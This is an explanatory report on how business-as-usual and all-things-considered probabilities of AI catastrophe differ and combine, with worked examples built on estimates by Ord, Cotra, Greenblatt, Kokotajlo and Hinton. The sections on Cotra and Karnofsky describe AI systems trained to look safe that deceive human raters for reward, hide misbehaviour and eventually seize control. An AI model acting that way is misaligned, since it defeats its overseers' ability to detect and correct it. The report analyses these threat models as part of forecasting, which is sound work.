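# Business-as-usual and all-things-considered probabilities of AI catastrophe

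## What are the two probabilities, and why do they differ?

A probability of AI catastrophe is someone's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to wipe out humanity or do it comparably permanent harm. People who publish such estimates often don't say what they assume about how everyone will act in the meantime. The business-as-usual probability is the chance of catastrophe if efforts to prevent it stay as they are. The all-things-considered probability, or overall probability, is the chance after allowing for whatever people are likely to do about the danger. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord drew this distinction explicitly in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future, and his two figures for the total risk from all such threats differ by a factor of two.

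### Ord's estimates

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (roughly, AI that pursues goals at odds with human values) at one in ten over the following hundred years. This was the largest of the risks Ord listed, which also included engineered pandemics at one in thirty and nuclear war at one in a thousand. Ord put the total risk from all causes at one in six. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on Ord's book, questions whether that margin is wide enough.

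All these figures allow for a response, meaning anything people do to lower the risk, such as safety research, regulation, treaties or slower development. Ord wrote that estimates of future risks often assume business as usual, with concern about the risks and spending on them staying at today's level. On that assumption, Ord's own estimates "would have been substantially higher". The book compares humanity's position to "Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun". Ord expected people to remove one bullet before pulling the trigger, and thought there might just be time to remove the other if they really tried. A revolver usually has six chambers, so two bullets give a risk of one in three, and removing one lowers it to the published one in six.

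In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord confirmed the higher probability of about one in three this century if humanity carries on mostly ignoring the risks. Koehler asked whether business as usual meant continuing roughly the current effort rather than making none, and Ord agreed that it did. The one in three therefore assumes that safety work continues at roughly its 2020 level. Ord said that near misses and signs of the technologies' power that nobody could ignore might prompt extra effort, and hoped that people who were already worried would persuade others sooner. Something similar has already happened with climate change. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 reassessment, Ord notes that action has pulled emissions below their business-as-usual path.

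The one in three covers all causes combined, so it does not give a figure for AI alone. Doubling the one in ten would assume that the expected response halves each risk separately. The total could also fall by half if the response removed most of the danger from pandemics and little of the danger from AI, or the reverse. How the reduction is divided matters because AI accounts for more than half of the one in six. *Critical review of The Precipice* quotes Ord's remark that the total is very sensitive to the estimates for the top few risks, which are among the least well understood.

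### What kind of number this is

An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a set that statisticians call a reference class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that AI catastrophe has no reference class, because it would be unlike any other event. The essay allows that this is a matter of degree, since even the insurer has to choose which drivers count as similar. Still, nobody can get a probability of AI catastrophe by counting past cases, so the number is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is. Someone who puts catastrophe at 20% is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball from a bag where one ball in five is red. Ord treated the published figures this way, and told Wiblin and colleagues that readers of the pages about each risk would not have to arrive at the same number.

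Ord's 10% estimate for AI is the product of two probabilities given in the interview: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do. The 20% is a conditional probability because it assumes the technology arrives, but it is not a business-as-usual figure. The 10% already allows for a response, so the 20% used to calculate it must too.

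A business-as-usual probability is conditional on an assumption about how people will behave, called its baseline. The probability means little until someone states the baseline, because "no change" could mean that safety spending stays constant, that it keeps growing at the same rate, or that the law stays the same, among other things.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against the will of humans, is narrower. Ord concentrated on an AI system seizing control because it seemed the most plausible route from AI to existential catastrophe, but he also mentioned a slow handover of power and deliberate misuse. Humans might survive a takeover, and they might also ruin their own future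 with AI without a takeover occurring.

Figures change meaning when people repeat them without these definitions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, a narrower event and an earlier deadline than Ord's. Two numbers for "the risk from AI" may therefore differ because they cover different events or dates, even if they use the same baseline.

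Much of the public discussion uses p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability of AI catastrophe. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, objects that people use it for several different outcomes and then talk past each other. One reader added that "it isn't conditioned on anything we actually do about AI risk". Another post, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, proposes that people should at least give two numbers: the chance of doom if somebody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) soon, with present techniques and under present conditions, and the chance of doom all things considered. It separates them because how hard the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it are fairly different questions. The post also reproduces a complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that what one wants is "action-conditional doom",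 the chance of catastrophe given a particular course of action.

"All things considered" has a second meaning in these discussions. *My p(doom) is 17.42%* reports an "inside-view" probability of 42.22% and an all-things-considered probability of 17.42%. The forecaster lowered the figure for fear of trusting an inside view too much, not because of an expected treaty or burst of safety research. Other writers similarly distinguish a final estimate from an independent impression, which is what a person would believe on their own reasoning before adjusting for the opinions of others. People can make this adjustment to either kind of probability, since they can have one independent impression about business as usual and another about the world as they expect it to go. In this report, "all-things-considered" always means that the figure averages in the expected responses.

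### A treaty that may or may not happen

Suppose a forecaster considers one possible response, an international treaty that limits the most dangerous AI development. The forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if governments don't sign a treaty and 10% if they do, and that there is a 50% chance they will sign one.

To find the overall probability, the forecaster weights each of the two conditional probabilities by the chance that its condition holds, and adds the results. With C for catastrophe and T for the treaty:

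P(C) = P(C given T) × P(T) + P(C given no T) × P(no T)

P(C) = 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20

The same calculation works with 1,000 equally likely futures. Governments sign the treaty in 500 of them, and 50 of those end in catastrophe. In the other 500 there is no treaty, and 150 end in catastrophe. That makes 200 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, or 20%.

The forecaster should answer 30% when asked how likely catastrophe is without a treaty, and 20% when asked how likely it is overall. Both answers are correct and come from the same beliefs. If one newspaper prints the 30% and another prints the 20%, a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the forecaster had grown more hopeful between the two interviews.

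The business-as-usual probability here is 30%, which assumes no treaty. It is 10 percentage points higher than the overall probability because the forecaster sees a 50% chance of a treaty that would lower the risk by 20 points (0.5 × 20 = 10). If the forecaster thought that governments would never sign a treaty, or that a signed treaty would achieve nothing, the two probabilities would be equal. A wide gap between someone's two probabilities therefore means that they think a response is fairly likely and would help a good deal.

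The same arithmetic applies to Ord's revolver, from which humanity removes exactly one bullet, lowering the risk from one in three to one in six. An even chance of removing both bullets or neither would also give one in six, which is half of one in three. The overall figure is an average, so readers can't tell from it whether its author expects a middling response or thinks a very good response and no response are equally likely.

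The forecaster's 30% and 20% are answers to different questions, and would be however precise the forecaster's beliefs about the treaty became, so the gap between them is not a margin of error. The choice of total matters even though Ord's margin of error for each entry, a factor of three, is wider than the factor of two between the two totals. An estimator who has misjudged how dangerous the technology is has probably got both totals wrong, and correcting the mistake will usually move both.

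### Which of the two to publish

Ord published the overall figures because they were his "actual best guesses" of the chance that the threats happen. He wrote that business-as-usual figures would have been misleading, since they would overstate the chance that humanity suffers a catastrophe. Ordinary forecasts also take expected responses into account. Anyone who estimates the chance that a house will burn down this year assumes that the fire brigade will respond to a fire.

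In the interview, Ord added that the overall figure is "just what a probability normally means", a best guess of the chance that something happens. He thought it much less clear what people mean by a guess that depends on certain trends staying level or continuing along the same path. He granted that the overall figure has its own difficulty, because it has to take into account whether people will follow the advice that comes with it.

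The argument for giving the business-as-usual probability is that a warning should describe what happens if people ignore it. An engineer who finds cracks in a bridge tells the council how likely the bridge is to fall if nobody repairs it. The engineer may fully expect the council to repair it after reading the report, which makes the overall chance of a collapse tiny. But if the report gave only that tiny chance, the council would have no reason to make the repair.

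Similarly, someone may believe that a race to build superintelligence would very probably end in disaster, but that governments will see this and slow the race down. That person's overall probability of catastrophe is low. A listener who hears only the low number may conclude that racing is fairly safe, which is close to the opposite of what the speaker thinks.

The reader who replied to King worried about the mood that a bare p(doom) creates, because it makes the risk seem fixed by nature, like the Planck constant, when it could rise or fall dramatically with what people do. That worry applies to any single number with no stated baseline, and a business-as-usual figure alone would not fully address it. Adding a second figure for the risk under, say, effective global regulation would help more.

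Ord also found this reasoning somewhat persuasive, and the interview includes the suggestion that "maybe the headline figure should be one in three". Ord thought that humanity could remove practically all of the risk if it made a serious effort, so the one in three is roughly the difference in risk between carrying on as before and making that effort.

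## What is held fixed when an estimate assumes that nobody changes course?

Ord's business-as-usual figure assumes that safety work continues at roughly its 2020 level. Other writers use the same phrase, or "by default", for anything from a world with no safety work at all to a world where everyone except the speaker does what they are likely to do. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), Holden Karnofsky says that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI run from about 1% to about 99%. He finds this unsurprising because nobody knows how much safety research will have grown by the time the technology arrives, or how seriously people will take the danger.

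### What each baseline includes

A world with no safety work at all is hard to picture, because companies do some of it to sell their products. A company whose customer-service chatbot insults people or gives them false information loses customers, so it trains the chatbot to stop. In Karnofsky's story of a catastrophe, developers test their systems and fix the problems they notice, and some onlookers conclude that the market is taking care of safety. The fixes eventually fail because they train the systems to avoid getting caught. An estimate that assumed no safety work would have to exclude these fixes too, and it's doubtful that the companies would then have anything to sell.

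An estimate that holds effort at today's level, as Ord's did, assumes that people continue the research and commercial repairs already under way. It doesn't hold knowledge fixed, since the same researchers will know more after another ten years of work. But the forecaster has to specify which measure of effort stays fixed. If developers spend ten times as much on making AI more capable while the safety budget stays the same in dollars, safety spending falls to a tenth of what it was relative to capability spending.

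A more generous assumption lets today's laws and trends continue. If 1,000 people work on safety and their number grows by 20% a year, there will be about 6,200 in ten years, whereas a forecaster who froze the headcount would still assume 1,000. This baseline counts only laws that governments have already passed, including those not yet in force. Climate modellers build similar scenarios from current policies. Karnofsky's related method, nearcasting, assumes that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world, for instance by speeding up science) arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. He compares it to asking where a ship is pointing now instead of where it will end up. The assumption is most realistic if the technology arrives soon, because the world then has less time to change.

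Some estimates fix the behaviour of only one community, usually the people who already worry about existential risk, while governments, companies and other academics can still react however the estimator expects. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has given a well-known estimate of this sort. The result will be close to the overall probability if the estimator expects most of the useful response to come from outside the community, and well above it if the estimator expects most of it to come from within.

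A person making a career decision may go further and assume that everyone else, including the safety community, acts as expected. The resulting estimate is almost the same as the overall probability for one researcher among thousands, but it might be very different for a president who can sign or refuse a treaty.

The estimated probability of catastrophe is usually lower when the baseline includes more of the expected response, but not always, because people may also do things that raise the risk, such as racing to build more powerful systems.

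### Cotra's and Karnofsky's assumptions

In 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold:

- Companies race forward. They try to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before they have models that could defeat all of humanity combined.
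- Familiar training methods scale far. Companies train larger and larger neural networks on harder and more varied tasks, rewarding them according to human judgements and other scores, and eventually get models that can advance science on their own.
- Companies make a "naive safety effort". They work hard on everyday behaviour but take only the most basic steps against a takeover.

Cotra thought it plausible that the training methods would scale, but she assumed racing and naive effort "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussing how to lower the risk. In her experience, conversations about the likelihood of a takeover kept turning to how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to set that question aside. A commenter on *The problem* suggests that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, talks about "default outcomes"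 for a similar reason, because nobody can be very confident about what happens between now and superintelligence.

The naive effort includes a good deal of safety work. Human raters reward honest and helpful behaviour and penalise deceit. When researchers find a model misbehaving, they change the training data or the reward, retrain it and check whether the problem has gone. Companies already used this procedure on commercial products, and Cotra expected it to produce a model that passed every safety test its developers could set.

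She expected a takeover anyway because human raters make mistakes. A model that understands how people are training it can sometimes earn more reward by deceiving them than by being honest, so training pushes it to look safe even if it isn't. The company then puts many copies to work on research that people can't follow in detail. Seizing control then becomes the best way for the model to secure its reward, or almost any other goal it might have. If people catch an early attempt and penalise it, the model may only learn to wait longer before trying again.

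Cotra's baseline leaves out training that acts directly on a model's internal computations, and advanced methods of using AI to help people supervise AI. Researchers were already working on both in 2022, so in this respect her baseline includes less safety work than Ord's. Karnofsky uses "by default" in much the same way when he writes in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that disaster is likely, adding in brackets that he means "in the absence of specific countermeasures".

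Cotra's conclusion leaves open how likely the three assumptions are. Someone who gave them a 20% chance of all being true would get a little over 10 percentage points of takeover risk from this scenario, and would still have to add the risk from all other scenarios. The assumptions also tend to come true together. Cotra notes that if companies race, their safety effort could turn out to be naive.

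Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) gives humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding a takeover even if the communities and research fields focused on existential risk from misaligned AI see "essentially no growth" in size or influence and produce no highly surprising insights.

He fixes nothing else, and he says these conditions don't seem to constrain the future very much. AI companies may still fear lawsuits enough to red-team their systems heavily, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour before customers or criminals do. They may train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous. Existing researchers can turn their current ideas into working methods. If people get safe AIs of roughly human ability, they can use them to help enforce standards on everyone else.

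Karnofsky also relies on luck. He thought it was favourable that the models of early 2023 had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning (training by reward), but guessed that the situation would become less favourable. Companies now use far more reinforcement learning, which weakens that part of his case.

Cotra's and Karnofsky's claims are compatible, even though Cotra could easily be quoted as a pessimist and Karnofsky as an optimist. A 70% chance of takeover, for example, would fit both Cotra's claim that takeover is "more likely than not" and Karnofsky's that the chance of avoiding it is more than 10%. Cotra also assumed, as Karnofsky did not, that companies would race and that their safety efforts would stay naive.

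### Learning that nobody acted

Suppose the council in the earlier example never repairs its cracked bridge. A resident who hears only that no repair took place might guess that a second engineer found the cracks harmless, and so think a collapse less likely than the first engineer did. Or the resident might guess that the council has run out of money and stopped inspecting its bridges, which would make a collapse more likely. The first engineer took the bridge and the council as they were and supposed that the repair didn't happen, without guessing why.

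The chance of AI catastrophe "if nobody acts" can refer to two probabilities, which can differ. The first, P(C | no response), is the chance of catastrophe given that there is no response. A forecaster who uses it treats the lack of a response as evidence and updates all their other beliefs to fit. The second, P(C | do(no response)), is the chance of catastrophe if something prevented the response but left the danger and the institutions unchanged. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation.

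For example, a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI will be hard to control or easy to control. If it is hard, the chance of catastrophe is 60% without a response and 30% with one. If it is easy, the chances are 10% and 5%. Systems that are hard to control cause more alarming accidents, so the forecaster expects people to respond 80% of the time if AI is hard to control and only 20% of the time if it is easy. In 1,000 equally likely futures:

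| | Futures with no response | Catastrophes in them | Futures with a response | Catastrophes in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 100 | 60 | 400 | 120 |
| AI is easy to control | 400 | 40 | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 500 | 100 | 500 | 125 |

Catastrophe occurs in 100 of the 500 futures with no response, so P(C | no response) is 20%. To find P(C | do(no response)), the forecaster removes the response from all 1,000 futures. Catastrophe then occurs in 300 futures where AI is hard to control and 50 where it is easy, so the probability is 35%.

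The overall probability is 22.5%, since 225 of the 1,000 futures end in catastrophe. A response halves the risk in both kinds of future, yet catastrophe is more common in the futures with a response (25%) than in those without (20%), just as houses with fire engines outside are more likely to burn down than other houses. Learning that nobody had responded would therefore lower this forecaster's estimate from 22.5% to 20%.

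The averaging formula from the treaty example needs the conditional probabilities. Here, half of 20% plus half of 25% gives the correct 22.5%. A forecaster who put 35% in place of the 20% would get 30% instead.

P(C | no response) can also be higher than P(C | do(no response)). Suppose the forecaster is sure how dangerous the technology is but unsure how well governments and companies work. If they work well, there is an 80% chance that they respond, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they don't, because they are still good at containing accidents. If they work badly, there is a 20% chance that they respond, and a 60% chance of catastrophe if they don't. If the two cases are equally likely, P(C | no response) is 52%, because governments and companies work badly in most of the futures with no response. P(C | do(no response)) is 40%, because it keeps the two cases equally likely.

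Liam Robins, a blogger in Washington, argued in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025) that Sam Altman or President Trump would "pull the plug" if they believed AI would kill their children. Since they hadn't, they presumably thought the risk was small or manageable, so Robins lowered his own estimate. He withdrew the argument a year later. By then he thought that silent officials had either missed the risk or been afraid to talk about it, and that some developers knew about the risk and went ahead anyway.

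Cotra stipulates how companies behave, which is closer to P(C | do(no response)) than to P(C | no response). Karnofsky writes that takeover is not certain "conditioned on" his assumptions, but people use that phrase loosely, and his argument doesn't depend on what we could infer about the danger from a stagnant safety field.

To assume that nobody changes course in a future full of alarming accidents, a forecaster has to suppose that people see the accidents and carry on as before. Any reason the forecaster imagines for this, such as a war or a corrupt government, may also change the risk.

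Yudkowsky's "action-conditional doom" also supposes that an action is taken, rather than treating the action as evidence. A footnote to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the companion website to his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends giving a separate probability for each response society could choose. These probabilities would distinguish two people who both put catastrophe at 80%, one because they think nothing would prevent it and the other because they think people could prevent it but won't.

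### Adjusting for other people's opinions

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given two figures for the existential threat from AI. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He said that his other figure, 10 to 20%, takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows. The higher figure is therefore his independent impression.

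People often repeat only one of these figures. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the figure above 50%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), reports an October 2026 interview with the *Guardian* in which Hinton put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 10 to 20%. Hinton had given both figures in the same answer in 2024, but someone comparing the two reports might think he had become much more hopeful in two years.

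Hinton doesn't treat the lower figure as precise either. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% seemed a reasonable enough estimate but that nobody knows how to make a good one. He told the *Guardian* that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen.

Hinton attached no assumption about safety work to either figure in the METR answer, so the drop from over 50% to 10–20% can't show how much he expects a response to help.

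Robins shows the adjustment step by step. He started from eleven claims that would each undermine the case for doom, such as that AI won't try to conquer the universe, gave most of them a probability, and arrived at 30.63%. He then multiplied this by three "Bayes factors", his name for the weight he gave to outside evidence:

- 0.75 because people have often predicted the end of the world and have so far been wrong
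- 0.2 because superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions, put the risk at 0.12% on average
- 0.6 because AI developers and top officials didn't seem alarmed

The result was 2.76%, but the calculation applied a Bayes factor to the probability instead of the odds. Applying it to the odds would have given nearly 4%. The three factors multiply to 0.09, so, as one reader pointed out, the answer could never have been above 9%, however strong the case for doom. Another reader noted that the study behind the 0.12% had deliberately sought forecasters sceptical about AI risk.

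In 2026 Robins adjusted differently, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' latest figure of 0.88% and 40% to his own new figure of 42.22%. This produced the 17.42% in the previous section. His own figure had risen only modestly, from what he now gave as 37.5% in 2025, so nearly all of the rise in the published number came from deferring less to other people.

The 30.63% that Robins called his "baseline" is an overall probability that he had not yet adjusted for anyone else's opinion. It is not a business-as-usual probability, because it already includes a 20% chance that people would spot a misaligned AI and stop it in time, and a 20% chance that researchers can find a way to align superintelligent systems.

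How far people should adjust is a separate dispute. *Common sense as a prior* mentions the "equal weight" view in philosophy, on which two people who are about equally likely to be right should give each other's opinions the same weight. Suppose the forecaster from the treaty example, who gave 30% without a treaty and 20% overall, meets an equally trustworthy colleague who gives 10% and 6%. If the forecaster takes the average each time, there are now four figures:

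| | Independent impression | Adjusted for the colleague's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (no treaty) | 30% | 20% |
| Overall (treaty possible) | 20% | 13% |

Both 20% figures are correct, but they mean different things. The bottom-left figure is lower than 30% because governments might sign a treaty. The top-right figure still assumes no treaty, and is lower because the forecaster might be wrong about the danger. If a treaty became impossible, the forecaster would have to discard both figures in the bottom row, but would keep the top row unless the news also changed their view of the danger. If the colleague turned out to know nothing about AI, the forecaster would have to discard the right-hand column instead.

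Both of Robins's 2025 figures belong in the bottom row, with 30.63% on the left and 2.76% on the right. Hinton's figure above 50% belongs on the left and his 10 to 20% on the right, but he hasn't said enough to show which row they belong in. The column also matters when someone combines several experts' estimates. Hinton's 10 to 20% already reflects the opinions of people he knows, so averaging it with their estimates counts those opinions twice.

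## How do estimates under different responses combine into one overall figure?

The treaty example had only two possible futures. Real governments and companies have many more options, from a slightly larger safety team to a worldwide halt, and the same weighted average works for any number of them.

### The formula and the gap

Let R₀ stand for business as usual and R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₙ for the other responses. Then:

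P(C) = P(R₀) × P(C given R₀) + P(R₁) × P(C given R₁) + … + P(Rₙ) × P(C given Rₙ)

The formula requires a list of possible responses, exactly one of which will happen, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. If two responses could happen together, the list needs a separate entry for that combination.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that nothing changes, a 30% chance of new safety laws in one country and a 20% chance of an international treaty. The forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if nothing changes, 30% with the laws and 10% with the treaty:

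P(C) = 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.20 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.31

The business-as-usual probability is 40% and the overall probability is 31%, a gap of 9 percentage points. To see where those points come from, note that multiplying the 40% by the three chances and adding the results gives 40% again, because the chances add up to 1. The forecaster can therefore subtract the overall sum from the business-as-usual figure one response at a time. With Σ meaning "add up over all the responses":

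P(C given R₀) − P(C) = Σ P(Rᵢ) × [P(C given R₀) − P(C given Rᵢ)]

Each response lowers the overall figure by its probability times the reduction in risk it brings. The laws lower it by 0.30 × 10 = 3 percentage points, and the treaty lowers it by 0.20 × 30 = 6. Business as usual doesn't lower it, since it brings no reduction.

The gap between the business-as-usual and all-things-considered probabilities is small when a forecaster thinks effective responses are unlikely or likely responses are weak. If one forecaster sees a 2% chance of a response that would remove all 40 points of risk, and another sees an 80% chance of a response that would remove one point, the gap is 0.8 points in both cases. Both would report 40% and 39.2%, even though they disagree widely about what people could achieve.

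A large gap is more informative. No response can remove more than the whole risk, so the chance that some response happens must be at least the gap divided by the business-as-usual figure. Ord's total falls by half, from one in three to one in six. If the one in three is the risk Ord would expect on learning that effort had stayed at its 2020 level, he must have thought there was at least an even chance that people would do more, and a higher chance if he expected their efforts to leave some of the risk.

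### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has published risks for several levels of response. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts efforts to prevent an AI takeover into five plans, in order of how much political will they require:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which gains about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI capabilities.
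- Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
- Under Plan C, the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months over its rivals and spends it on safety.
- Under Plan D, the company as a whole shows little interest, and a small team inside it does what it can with limited computing power.
- Under Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he told his colleague Buck Shlegeris that the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI was about 35%, "just unconditional". He also gave a 50% chance of anything going catastrophically wrong, which includes takeover and other outcomes such as authoritarian power grabs. Only the 35% can be compared directly with the risks under the five plans, which are also risks of takeover.

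The table shows how the risks under such plans combine into one overall figure. Only the 7% and 75% risks are Greenblatt's. The other risks, evenly spaced between them, are invented, as is the chance of each plan.

| Plan | Risk of takeover | Chance of the plan | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 5% | 0.35% |
| B | 24% (invented) | 15% (invented) | 3.6% |
| C | 41% (invented) | 40% (invented) | 16.4% |
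| D | 58% (invented) | 30% (invented) | 17.4% |
| E | 75% | 10% (invented) | 7.5% |
| Total | | 100% | 45.25% |

The invented total is about 10 points above Greenblatt's 35%. Someone who accepted both these chances and the 35% would have to put the average risk under Plans B, C and D at about 32%, instead of the 44% in the table.

Greenblatt's three actual figures alone limit how likely Plans A and E can be. If Plan A is the safest of the five and Plan E the most dangerous, and if his figures from the two occasions can be used together, Plan E can have a chance of at most 41%. Even if every other plan carried a risk of only 7%, a higher chance of Plan E would push the total above 35%. By the same reasoning, Plan A can have a chance of at most 59%.

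The 35% also implies that Greenblatt expects the plans between the two extremes to reduce risk substantially. If Plan E has a 10% chance, the other four must have an average risk of about 31%, less than half the risk under Plan E. International cooperation could explain this low average only if it were quite likely. If Plans A and B together have a 20% chance and both carry a risk of just 7%, Plans C and D must still average about 37%. On these assumptions, a company that uses a few months' lead for safety work, or even a small team inside a reluctant company, would on average remove about half the risk under Plan E, where nobody tries.

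*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a later document, fits awkwardly with that result. It summarises a rough draft by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen about what a responsible company should do under Plan C, here with a lead of one to twelve months. The draft calls a misaligned AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to act much less reasonably in practice. If "most likely" means above 50%, and Plans D and E are at least as dangerous, then Plans A and B would need a combined chance of at least 35% to keep the total down to 35%. Greenblatt may only have meant that takeover was the most likely of several outcomes, which could be true at a risk of 37%. He may also have grown more pessimistic since giving the 35%.

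### Which plan is business as usual?

Greenblatt's business-as-usual figure depends on which plan counts as business as usual. If it is Plan E, his two figures are 75% and 35%, a gap of 40 points. But Plan E involves almost no effort, so Plan D or even Plan C may better match a baseline like Ord's, which holds effort at its present level.

The choice of baseline doesn't affect the overall figure, because the sum includes every plan whichever one the forecaster calls business as usual. The gap between the business-as-usual estimate and the overall figure, however, depends heavily on that choice. In the invented table, it is about 30 points with Plan E as the baseline and about 13 with Plan D.

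With Plan D as the baseline, Plan E narrows the gap between the business-as-usual and overall probabilities, because under Plan E people do less about safety than they do now. This could happen if, for instance, a company dissolved its safety team. In the table, Plan E has a 10% chance and raises the risk by 17 points, which narrows the gap by 1.7 points. A forecaster who expects safety efforts to shrink could have an overall probability above the business-as-usual one.

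### Kokotajlo's slowdown

Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group widely known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. In July 2026 the group published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, according to the group's announcement, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They ban the runaway progress that could follow once AI systems do AI research by themselves, and each country can check what is happening in the other's data centres.

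In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded that month, Kokotajlo said that the scenario's authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at roughly 5% to 20%. The range reflects differences among the authors' estimates rather than one person's uncertainty. He put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan goes ahead, though he said different people had different answers. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

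These estimates don't independently support Greenblatt's. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt among the scenario's six authors, and both versions of Plan A involve about ten years of international restraint. The 15% and Greenblatt's 7% also cover different events, since Kokotajlo worries about both AI systems and small groups seizing power.

Kokotajlo gave no overall figure in the interview. He thought it more likely than not "under current conditions" that AIs would turn on people. He also thought that humanity would probably solve the problem of alignment if it carried out Plan A really well, but his all-things-considered view was that it wouldn't solve it in time. Those remarks suggest an overall probability somewhere above 50%. Assume, for the sake of the calculation, that it is 60%, and that the plan has a 10% chance. If x is the risk without the plan:

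0.60 = 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × x

x = (0.60 − 0.015) ÷ 0.90 = 0.65

The risk without the plan is therefore 65%, only 5 percentage points above the overall figure. The next table shows the same calculation for other overall figures and for both ends of the authors' range.

| Assumed overall risk | Risk without the plan, if its chance is 5% | If its chance is 10% | If its chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
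| 40% | 41% | 43% | 46% |
| 60% | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| 80% | 83% | 87% | 96% |

With a 5% chance of the plan, the overall risk and the risk without the plan are nearly the same in every row, so an author could give either figure in an interview without misleading anyone much. With a 20% chance, the gap is wider, reaching 16 points when the overall risk is 80%. Someone who gives the plan a 20% chance and puts the risk under it at 15% can't consistently hold an overall probability above 83%, because the risk without the plan would have to exceed 100%.

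Kokotajlo can thus regard Plan A as a huge improvement while his overall probability stays close to the risk without it. In the 60% example, the risk is 50 points lower under the plan, but the plan has only a 10% chance of happening, so it lowers the overall probability by just 5 points. That small gap doesn't mean he thinks little of the plan.

"Without the plan" is still not business as usual. The scenario describes four alternatives:

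- Plan D, the default, in which companies race as fast as they can.
- Plan C, in which the United States slows down by a few months but stays ahead of China.
- Plan B, which adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects.
- Plan S, a complete shutdown.

The overall figure of 65% averages the risk over all the responses. If the risk under Plan D were 75%, the gap between business as usual and the overall figure would be 15 points. Plan A would account for 6 of those points (0.10 × 60), and the other 9 would come from futures in which people followed neither plan. The less ambitious responses can contribute more to the gap than the best one because they are more likely.

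### Which inputs matter most

Some of the three inputs in Kokotajlo's case affect the result much more than others. The table shows the effect of raising each input separately by 10 percentage points, starting from the 10% chance, the 15% risk with the plan and the 65% risk without it.

| | Overall risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60% | 5 points |
| Risk without the plan rises to 75% | 69% | 6 points |
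| Chance of the plan rises to 20% | 55% | 10 points |
| Risk with the plan rises to 25% | 61% | 4 points |

The overall figure depends mostly on the risk without the plan, because there is a 90% chance that the plan won't happen. A forecaster who wants a better overall estimate should therefore spend most of the time on the most likely futures. If the 15% risk that Kokotajlo recalled for Plan A were wrong by 10 points, the overall probability would change by only one point.

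The gap depends mostly on how likely the plan is to happen, which is a political judgement. Two of the scenario's authors could agree on every technical question, with a 65% risk without the plan and 15% with it, and still report overall figures of 62.5% and 55% because one gives the plan a 5% chance and the other 20%. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone can predict such things well. He said that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years, once AI has changed the situation. His example was the Trump administration, which went from opposing all AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of an Anthropic model.

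No single one of Greenblatt's five plans need dominate the total risk. In the invented table, Plans C and D together account for about three quarters of it. Raising the risk under Plan C by 10 percentage points would raise the total by 4 points, while the same increase under Plan A would raise it by half a point.

### When danger prompts the response

Governments are more likely to act if they can see that something is going wrong. Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten) summarizes a scenario in which the US government proposes a deal to China only after several alarming incidents convince it that events are out of control. Alexander contributed some of the scenario's text.

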